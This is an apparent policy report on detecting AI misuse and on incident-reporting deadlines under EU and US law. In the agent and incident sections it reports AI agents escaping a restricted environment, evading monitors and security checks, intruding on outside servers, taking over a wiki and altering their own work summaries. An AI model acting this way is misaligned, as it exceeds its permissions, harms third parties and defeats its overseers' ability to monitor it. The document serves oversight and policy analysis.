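Once a developer releases a model, millions of people give it tasks the developer did not choose, and a few of those people want help with a crime. The developer can look for such misuse before the model acts (blocking checks), soon afterwards (delayed review) and much later, in stored logs (retrospective review).

Suppose a fraudster asks a model to write messages that appear to come from a bank. A blocking check can stop the request. If it doesn't, delayed review an hour later may show that the same account has asked for forty versions, each in the name of a different bank, and the developer can suspend the account. Three months later, after the police have described the fraud, retrospective review can find other accounts that used the same wording.

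| | Blocking check | Delayed review | Retrospective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a result | Milliseconds to seconds | Seconds to days | Weeks to months |
| Cost per interaction | Has to be tiny, because the check runs on everything | Higher, but only for a small share of interactions | Low for a search for a known phrase, high if a model rereads everything |
| Context available | The conversation so far | The whole conversation and the account's other recent activity | All stored logs, and anything investigators have learnt since |
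| Action still possible | Refuse the request or stop the action | Pause the agent, suspend the account, limit the damage | Warn victims, repair damage, improve the other checks |

### Keeping a blocking check fast and cheap

The simplest blocking check is a second language model that reads everything the first one reads. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this could double the cost of the service (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A cheaper option is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

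Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Their system, which protects Anthropic's Claude models, works in two stages. A probe monitors every conversation as the model writes and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. During a month-long trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran the larger classifier on everything. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation needed, compared with 23% for its first generation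 of these classifiers.

The probe averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't cut off a harmless answer. As with the CUSUM test, fewer false alarms mean a longer wait, but here the wait is only a few words.

Google DeepMind researchers built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because a request to find a weakness in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. A probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

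Each extra stage of checking adds delay. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), sending most samples to the last stage of a classifier raised the delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds, a difference no user would notice. A model that reasons about each case can take several seconds. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning-based checker separately from the main model so that users don't have to wait. If the checker finishes after the answer has gone out, the check is a delayed review and can't take the answer back.

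Blocking checks also miss things. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat Anthropic's system and found one serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do little against attackers who keep adapting. Developers therefore need later checks even when the blocking check is good.

### 50,000 false alarms a day

A service might handle 10 million interactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its fast check catches 99 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it raises about 50,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 500 is correct. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take people about 4,200 hours a day, the work of more than 500 full-time staff.

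The developer could add a slower second model that removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 95 of the 99 true ones. Staff would then have 595 flags to read, which would take about 50 hours, and roughly one flag in six would be correct. The second model would also add delay and increase the number of harmful interactions missed each day from one to five.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an idea of what the second model might cost, though its experiments used security logs rather than conversations with an AI. A language model took 0.9 or 6.1 seconds to judge an alert, depending on the model, and cost about 0.08 or 0.9 cents. At the higher figures, judging 50,000 flags a day would cost about $450 and require four copies of the model. Judging all 10 million interactions would cost $90,000 a day and require more than 700 copies.

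In the same experiments, using several stages greatly reduced the workload. Out of 422,509 events a day, 85 alerts reached the language model. Analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts, including some severe ones that bypassed the model, and two or three were false. But these figures don't show how many real attacks the earlier stages discarded.

The developer also has to decide whether the second model runs before or after an answer is sent. If it runs before, one user in 200 waits about six seconds. If it runs after, nobody waits, but the 99 harmful answers have already been sent. The developer could instead hold back only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and let ordinary text through.

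Human reviewers add a much longer delay. If they all work from nine to five, a flag raised at 17:01 waits almost 16 hours. Sidhu and colleagues expect that catching incidents without overloading staff will become harder as AI systems grow. In this example, doubling the traffic would double the number of flags.

### Agents that work for hours

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm when an agent works for hours. An agent that does a company's accounts might look up an employee's bank details at 10:00, add a new payee at noon and approve a payment at 16:00. Each action is a normal part of the job. Only someone who looks at all three will notice that the agent has paid a supplier's money into the employee's account.

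OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff told the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The instructions for the public project it was working on were to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the project's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they met that restriction.

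In another case, the model took steps that could each look acceptable but were leading to an outcome OpenAI would not have approved. The company also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long sessions. A check in the first hour of a session is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in the tenth.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. McGregor and Hostetler had recommended using incidents this way three years earlier, in *Data-Centric Governance* (2023). They proposed automatic tests throughout a system's life, because staff who rely on manual review have to catch up with systems that keep changing. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

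If an agent pauses automatically until the user replies, a slow reply delays the work but doesn't give the agent more time to do harm. But the user may approve a dangerous step because they want the task finished.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It does not give detection or false-alarm rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

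OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It published this on 20 July, the day it linked its test agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The claim covered internal use of one model rather than the hacking tests, but the attack had been in OpenAI's records for a week without anyone there recognising it. Seeing no problems is weak evidence unless somebody has searched thoroughly.

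Reviewing whole sequences takes more computation than checking single actions. If a monitor rereads the entire session after every action, it reads about 500,000 actions in total over a session of 1,000. Reviewing after every 50 actions reduces the total to 10,500, but an agent that acts every ten seconds then goes about eight minutes between reviews. Developers can also reduce the work by storing and reusing some of the monitor's earlier computation.

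The monitor also needs complete and timely logs. In the security-log experiments, when some records arrived late and 2% never arrived, the median detection delay for one method that combines weak signals rose from 2.7 to 5.3 seconds, and the share of attacks it found fell from 62% to 58%. Rules that match a known sign of attack found as many attacks as before but took 0.84 seconds longer.

By September 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring customers' use in this way. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

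This makes a fall in alerts harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better behaviour, and its other tests support this. But a monitor would also raise fewer flags if less of the model's activity were visible to it.

### Problems that people report first

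Automated checks usually find only the kinds of problem they were designed to find. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of these incidents, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

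One explanation is that the services were new. Almost half were still in development or on preview release, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents these monitors reported, compared with 3.8% in other services. They made up 6.6% of the incidents that people reported.

Finding a problem automatically also helped engineers fix it sooner. A monitor's alert often named the faulty service and linked to a repair guide, while reports from people went to the wrong team more often. On average, engineers took 72% longer to deal with generative AI incidents than with incidents in other services. Microsoft didn't allow the researchers to publish the actual times.

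These figures give little information about misuse. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about half involved poor performance, such as slow or failing services, and 36% were failures to set up a model or its resources. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. A customer whose service stops working has good reason to complain, but a fraudster won't report that the model helped, and the victim may not know that anyone used AI.

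The 38.3% also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The study covers a single company. It ends in early 2024, so the share may have changed as monitors improved.

Developers who rely on people to report problems need to make reporting easy. Of the eleven public safety frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues compared, only six explicitly described reporting channels.

### What outsiders learn, and how late

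Most of what a developer sees never leaves the company, though some developers publish reports on the misuse they have found. Stein and colleagues cite two that OpenAI published in 2024, one on state-affiliated attackers and the other on covert influence operations. Such reports can help other developers recognise the same methods, but the company chooses which cases to include and when to publish.

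Suppose a developer publishes a misuse report every six months and takes two months to prepare each one. If the cases are spread evenly over the period, the average case is five months old on publication and the oldest is eight. That may be soon enough for a government planning next year's police training, but it is probably too late for another developer facing the same fraudster. A private warning on the day of discovery would help that developer more.

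Studies of ordinary use can be broader but have their own gaps. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, which shows how far the technology has spread but not what happens in a conversation. WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, contains the text, but the users agreed to share it, and people who know others will read their messages may leave out the most sensitive ones.

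A public sample of conversations can mislead. In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues set a classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection, but it refused 0.038% of Anthropic's real traffic. An outsider with only WildChat would have overestimated the refusal rate by a factor of more than two.

Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to request data from companies directly. Besides totals by industry, they suggest requesting figures on use by region, minutes of downtime each month, how often AI applications use tools such as web browsers, and how many requests companies refuse and accounts they close. Regional figures could show whether places that use more AI do better economically. Figures on tool use would help officials judge how far systems can act on their own.

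If a developer closes 500 accounts for misuse in March and 1,000 in April, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have installed a better classifier. Stein and colleagues also warn that companies might search less hard for misuse if high numbers make them look bad, and that published details could help attackers.

Governments can ask AI companies for data or require it by law. Requests are more flexible, but the companies that agree may not be typical. A law covers every company, although officials have to know what to ask for. Britain's Office for National Statistics offers a model for both. It can require businesses to answer its surveys, and it receives regular totals from payment companies. AI companies could send officials similar totals every week without including anyone's conversations.

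But weekly totals would not be enough to investigate a new problem. Officials would have to notice something odd in the totals, request more detail and analyse the answer. They might have to repeat this several times, so if each round took a month, the investigation could take several months.

### Privacy and deleted logs

Users share medical, legal and family matters with AI systems and expect them to stay private. Stein and colleagues say that anyone who monitors this material directly needs the users' consent or methods that protect the users' identities. Developers' own checks for misuse are usually highly automated, so few employees need to read conversations.

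Protecting identities can delay a finding. Suppose a developer shares a category of use with officials only once it contains at least 1,000 conversations, so that nobody can pick out an individual. A new kind of fraud that appears 100 times a day would go unreported for ten days. A lower limit would reveal it sooner but make individuals easier to identify. Removing names would not fully protect them, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

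Privacy rules also limit how long companies can keep logs. EU data protection law, for example, lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible, but they acknowledge that this can leave investigators without enough detail to trace an incident.

Suppose OpenAI had kept its agents' logs for only 30 days and stopped deleting them on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The oldest surviving entry would have dated from 20 June, one day too late to show an agent entering the Medicare portal.

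Storing data only briefly matters less when misuse is ongoing, because investigators can find this week's examples even if last month's are gone. But they cannot tell when the misuse began or warn the earliest victims.

One compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and keep the flagged ones. In the example with 10 million interactions a day, keeping only the 595 flags that reach staff would lose all five of the harmful interactions that get through. If the developer instead keeps everything the fast check flagged, it stores about 0.5% of the traffic and preserves four of the five, losing only the one that no check flagged.

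A developer can also keep basic details of the other interactions for longer, such as the time, a coded account number and the tools the model used. These might show that an agent contacted a hospital's server, but probably not why.

### Choosing a response in time

A monitor's finding may justify anything from refusing one request to withdrawing a model. More drastic responses affect more people, so they need better evidence, which usually takes longer to gather.

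| Response | Speed needed | Suitable case | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an output or action | Milliseconds to seconds | A request for help building a weapon | One user loses an answer |
| Suspend an account | Minutes to hours | A fraudster who sends messages all day | One customer loses the service |
| Restrict a feature | Hours to days | Many accounts misusing the same tool | Everyone who uses the feature loses it |
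| Withdraw a model | Hours to days | A model that behaves dangerously across many tasks | Every customer has to switch models |

These times are approximate, and the right delay depends on how fast the harm grows. A fraudster who sends 200 messages an hour will have sent 100 if the developer suspends the account after half an hour, and 4,800 if the developer takes a day. Suspension may only slow the fraudster down, because opening another account can be easy.

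Some responses are milder than suspension. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users its systems have flagged as possibly high risk, so a user flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps their account.

Restricting a feature before anyone has misused it avoids having to detect and respond to misuse before it does harm. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first. The drawback is that legitimate security staff outside the group have to wait for tools they could use to defend their own systems.

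Withdrawing a model is faster if the developer has an earlier version ready. At Microsoft, engineers resolved 15% of the serious generative AI incidents by returning to an earlier version of the software or its settings, and 8% by changing the code, which takes longer. Returning to an earlier model doesn't help if it has the same fault.

All these responses require control over the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model without an account, and the developer's checks and logs don't cover those copies. The developer can take the files off its website or release a safer version, and cloud companies can stop hosting the model, but none of these steps deletes the copies on private machines.

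OpenAI experienced this on a small scale when its long-running model posted on GitHub. The company quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method. Six record-setting entries later cited it, including one by a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A developer that publishes a model's weights can withdraw the model only until the first download, which may come within minutes of release.

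## Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Developers often need help to undo the harm from an incident. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's server, only the hospital can close the security hole, and other hospitals with the same software need a warning. Several laws therefore give developers a fixed time to report serious incidents to a public authority.

### The deadlines in Europe and the United States

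Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls. The company that puts such a system on the market has 15 days to report a serious incident. It has 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay", as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes, but it gives no number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For other serious incidents they have 2, 10 or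 15 days, as under Article 73.

Three US states have their own reporting deadlines for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill printed in January, sets out its terms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which also allows 72 hours, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

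| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Time starts when the company | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Not specified | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
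| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office | August 2025, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
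| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Has facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 |

The 24-hour warnings in the three states go to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 depends on the legal category of high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before those dates.

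From January 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour limit. Each state's law lets the developer follow a federal rule instead if the state accepts that rule as equivalent or stricter. A federal deadline of 15 days would therefore probably satisfy only California.

### Why a deadline doesn't speed up detection

Every fixed deadline in these rules starts when the developer learns of the incident. None of them limits the detection delay.

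Suppose a company makes an agent that ranks emergency calls and sells it to ambulance services in Europe and the United States. In January 2028, the agent starts overriding the operators. It moves an urgent call to the end of the queue, and the caller dies. The company replaces the agent a week later for unrelated reasons. Nobody reads the logs until 55 days after the death, when an engineer finds out what happened. Assume that the underlying model is large enough for all the laws to apply, and that overriding the operators counts as a loss of control.

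| Rule | Time allowed after discovery | Last day for the report, counted from the death |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 3 days | Day 58 |
| Article 73 and the EU code | 10 days | Day 65 |
| California | 15 days | Day 70 |
| Article 55 | Without undue delay | No fixed day |

If the agent were still ranking calls, the three state laws would require a warning by day 56.

The company could report on any of these days and still obey the law. Replacing California's limit with New York's would bring the last permitted reporting date forward by 12 days out of 70, while finding the problem after 10 days instead of 55 would bring it forward by 45.

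A deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident can also discourage developers from searching for incidents, because one that never searches may never have anything to report. OpenAI's review of its old logs cost more than $500,000 a day. In New York and Illinois, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the cost of two days of that review, and it applies to incidents the developer knows about.

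The state laws counter this indirectly by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. New York can fine developers for breaking their frameworks, so a company that promised daily log reviews and skipped them would be liable. But each company writes its own commitments and can make them too vague to break easily.

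It can also be unclear when a company has discovered something. OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board at least eight days before their leaders recognised its importance. Under California's wording, a developer might argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation confirms one. New York's second trigger makes that argument harder, because the reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if nobody has reached a formal conclusion.

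Lawmakers could count the deadline from the incident instead. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's limit as 15 days from the incident, though the enacted law counts from discovery. If the limit ran from the incident, the ambulance company would have been 40 days late when its engineer opened the logs. Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to look for incidents early. But a company that found an incident on day 16 would already have broken the law and might be tempted not to report it.

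The US rules on medical record breaches, under a 1996 law called HIPAA, offer a compromise. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A hospital therefore can't postpone the deadline by ignoring its alarms, but it isn't at fault if it searched properly and found nothing. Someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable diligence for an AI developer with 50 petabytes of logs.

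### Events that injure nobody

The three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
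- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception can apply when nobody has suffered harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify under the California law. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web, but there are no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion. That leaves deception as the possible ground for reporting it. The Next Web also reports that METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might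 not apply. A lawyer could still argue that the evasion did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law gives no way to measure such an increase and leaves the first judgement to the developer.

Less dramatic events are even less likely to qualify as reportable incidents. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki takeover does not clearly fit either category. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a failed attempt does not count.

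Lawmakers have a practical reason to leave out harmless events, since there may be a great many. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 cases of just one kind of misbehaviour, in which an unreleased model changed the summaries it used to continue its own work. If each case needed its own report, a small office could spend its time on paperwork about harmless events. But the first notes on the OpenAI agents' message board also hurt nobody, and a law that covered only harmful events would have excluded the only warnings that came early enough to prevent the attack. Lawmakers could instead require a quarterly count of harmless cases by type and full reports only for harmful ones.

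### Models that never reach the market

The gaps in the EU's rules are almost the opposite of those in the three states' laws. The state laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it, and the states' report forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A death caused by an unreleased model would therefore count as a reportable incident, but a harmless break-in by the same model probably would not.

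In the EU, a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable under the code even if nobody is hurt. However, The Next Web says the duties in Article 55 begin only when a developer places a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. Under the legal analysis that Ansari cites, the Act applies more broadly. If that analysis is right and the attack was serious enough, the code's 5-day reporting period would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its agents' involvement. The report would have been due on 25 July, two weeks after the intrusion began.

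OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to models that the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. An employee who found an internal agent on someone else's server would have to work out whether the framework covered the incident before knowing whether a legal deadline had started.

When no reporting duty clearly applies, governments can get information in slower ways, such as subpoenas. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena can produce more detail than an incident form, but officials can't send one until they know something happened.

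### OpenAI's voluntary framework

Some of these events now fall under a scheme that OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company uses "misalignment" broadly, for behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

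| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little more investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notice to a third party | None |

For a case that enters its track on a Monday, the two limits come to 8 and 16 calendar days.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the track for larger investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The scheme therefore has no fixed deadline for the cases in which outsiders are most likely to need information. A public report about a vulnerability that is still open could help attackers, so there is some reason to delay publication. But the victim needs a private message long before then, and a separate deadline for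 notifying victims would not have forced OpenAI to publish early.

OpenAI's main reason for the scheme is that its earlier disclosures were irregular. The company said it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model, ITPro reports. The new process should let it publish a case before it has fully solved the problem. OpenAI also says the industry has no explicit standard for such disclosures and hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

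The oldest case in the six reports that came with the announcement happened in October 2025, about 11 months earlier. A model couldn't find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and cited the file. In another case, from April 2026, agents that had to complete a workbook with local files shared those files over the public internet. The Indian Express says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also recently reported similar cases months after they happened.

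Critics object that OpenAI still decides what the public hears. Gulf News calls the scheme "voluntary and company-run", with limited visibility for researchers and governments. For example, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover of the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later explained that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The same article says OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

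OpenAI's argument for leaving out cases that resemble earlier ones is weak, because readers then can't tell whether the behaviour has stopped or become common. OpenAI warns that its six reports describe individual instances and shouldn't be used to judge how often misalignment happens. Adding a monthly count of similar cases to each report would fix much of this problem without a new investigation.

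The time limits also depend on someone noticing and flagging the case. Even if the six days start with the flag, a case that sits unflagged in the logs for three months will appear more than three months late.

### Immediate notice or a finished analysis

After the Medicare breach, governments asked to be told about incidents much sooner. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the big AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Australia's prime minister complained about the wait and about the email to a public mailbox.

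Two days after Shanmugam spoke, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once the company was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no number of days and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, he also said the difficulty is that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from the company, while others "just want to know as soon as we know".

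The disagreement is partly about what "immediately" means. OpenAI would begin counting only when it was confident, which can take a company weeks. Reasonable belief, the standard in New York and Illinois, requires less evidence. A log entry showing that an agent had retrieved files from a government server might be enough, even if nobody yet knew which files or how it got them.

Still, analysing possible incidents before reporting them can prevent unnecessary work. Suppose a developer's search finds 20 possible intrusions, and two weeks of analysis would show that only 5 are real. If the developer immediately writes to all 20 organisations and each spends two working days checking its systems, the 15 that had no intrusion waste a total of 30 working days. The other 5 can fix the security hole two weeks sooner. The earlier fix justifies the wasted work if the hole exposes patient records,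 but not if it exposes only a list of office hours.

A developer that waits for a complete account of an incident before warning the affected organisation can take longer to produce that account, because the organisation can help with the analysis. The organisation may be able to tell from its logs within an hour whether an agent got into its systems, while the developer has records of only its own side of the exchange, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

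Lehane compared the problem to software vulnerabilities, which have established disclosure norms. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately at once and publishes the details later, often after 90 days. This practice treats warning those at risk and informing the public as separate decisions, whereas OpenAI's framework and much of the public argument combine them. An organisation at risk can receive a warning on the first day even if the public has to wait for a full report.

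OpenAI says it supports legislation on reporting and is working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal protocols. Lehane thinks each government should choose its own deadline, within a common set of standards. Common standards would help with the contents of a report but not its timing. If an agent touched systems in Singapore, Australia and Germany, and their deadlines were 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days, the 24-hour deadline would probably become the effective one for all three, because news from one country would soon reach the others.

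### Reporting in stages

A company can satisfy both sides by sending a short warning first and adding what it learns in later reports. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity already requires this of operators of important services, such as energy companies and hospitals. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. In the early warning, they have to state little more than whether someone may have caused the incident deliberately and whether it could affect other countries.

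If OpenAI had followed this timetable after documenting the Medicare access on 12 August, it would have sent the first warning by 13 August instead of 10 September. The timetable would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the access.

Some AI rules also divide reporting into stages. Article 73 lets a company send an incomplete report and complete it later. Signatories of the EU code must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The laws in California and New York are weaker, because a developer that learns more after its initial report "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. The initial report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so a state might never learn the cause. New York's office can write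 further rules, and the law suggests they could cover information gathered after an incident.

A follow-up report may not correct omissions in the first, as a case from vehicle safety shows. In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring companies with automated vehicles to report serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten days. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports. NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024.

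The second deadline did not correct the first report because the same company wrote both. Requiring evidence along with the summary may fix this. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law that makes companies publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did, according to The Next Web. Publishing everything could expose users' data or unpatched vulnerabilities. A developer could instead give the relevant logs to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could compare them with the written account.

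In June 2025, NHTSA extended its one-day limit for reporting serious crashes to five days. Very short deadlines take time from the people dealing with the emergency, and a first report written in a day may contain little reliable information. Four extra days probably do little harm when a crash has ended, but an agent still moving through a network could do more damage in that time. A single limit for both would be too long for the agent or needlessly strict for the crash.

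*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that US state notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average. The estimate relies on states having adopted the laws at different times. The effect is modest, and it concerns notices to customers, who can cancel a card or watch their accounts. The study doesn't separate quick notices from slow ones, so it supports requiring notice but not any particular deadline. Few victims of an AI agent could protect themselves as simply as by cancelling a card, but notice could often help an organisation that runs a vulnerable server more than it helps those customers.

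### What the recipient has to do

A report that meets a 72-hour deadline achieves nothing if nobody opens it. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in a shared mailbox for 35 and a half hours. New York's law requires large developers to name three people who will answer the government's questions, but it sets no hours for the office that receives incident reports. A government that wants immediate notice needs a published address that is staffed at all hours, and a way for the staff to verify the sender's identity.

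The staff who receive incident reports also have to sort them. California and New York require their offices to review developers' reports but set no deadline, and they let the offices decide whether to review reports from the public. Suppose an office has two analysts, each report takes one analyst two working days to review, and 30 reports arrive every month. The analysts can finish about 20 a month, so after six months 60 reports are waiting, which is three months' work. If an analyst spent fifteen minutes sorting each report when it arrived, this would take less than one working day a month, and the office could review the dangerous ones first.

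European law is more specific. Under Article 73, the national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. In the ambulance example, the first official action could therefore come as late as day 72. Under NIS2, the authority should reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible and include initial feedback, so the operator knows someone has read the warning.

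The recipient of a report also needs the power to act on it. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services review reports, pass them to other agencies and publish yearly totals, but doesn't authorise it to order a developer to stop an agent. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. An office that can't order a developer to stop an agent can still help by quickly contacting an agency that can, but the two need an agreement in place before an incident occurs.

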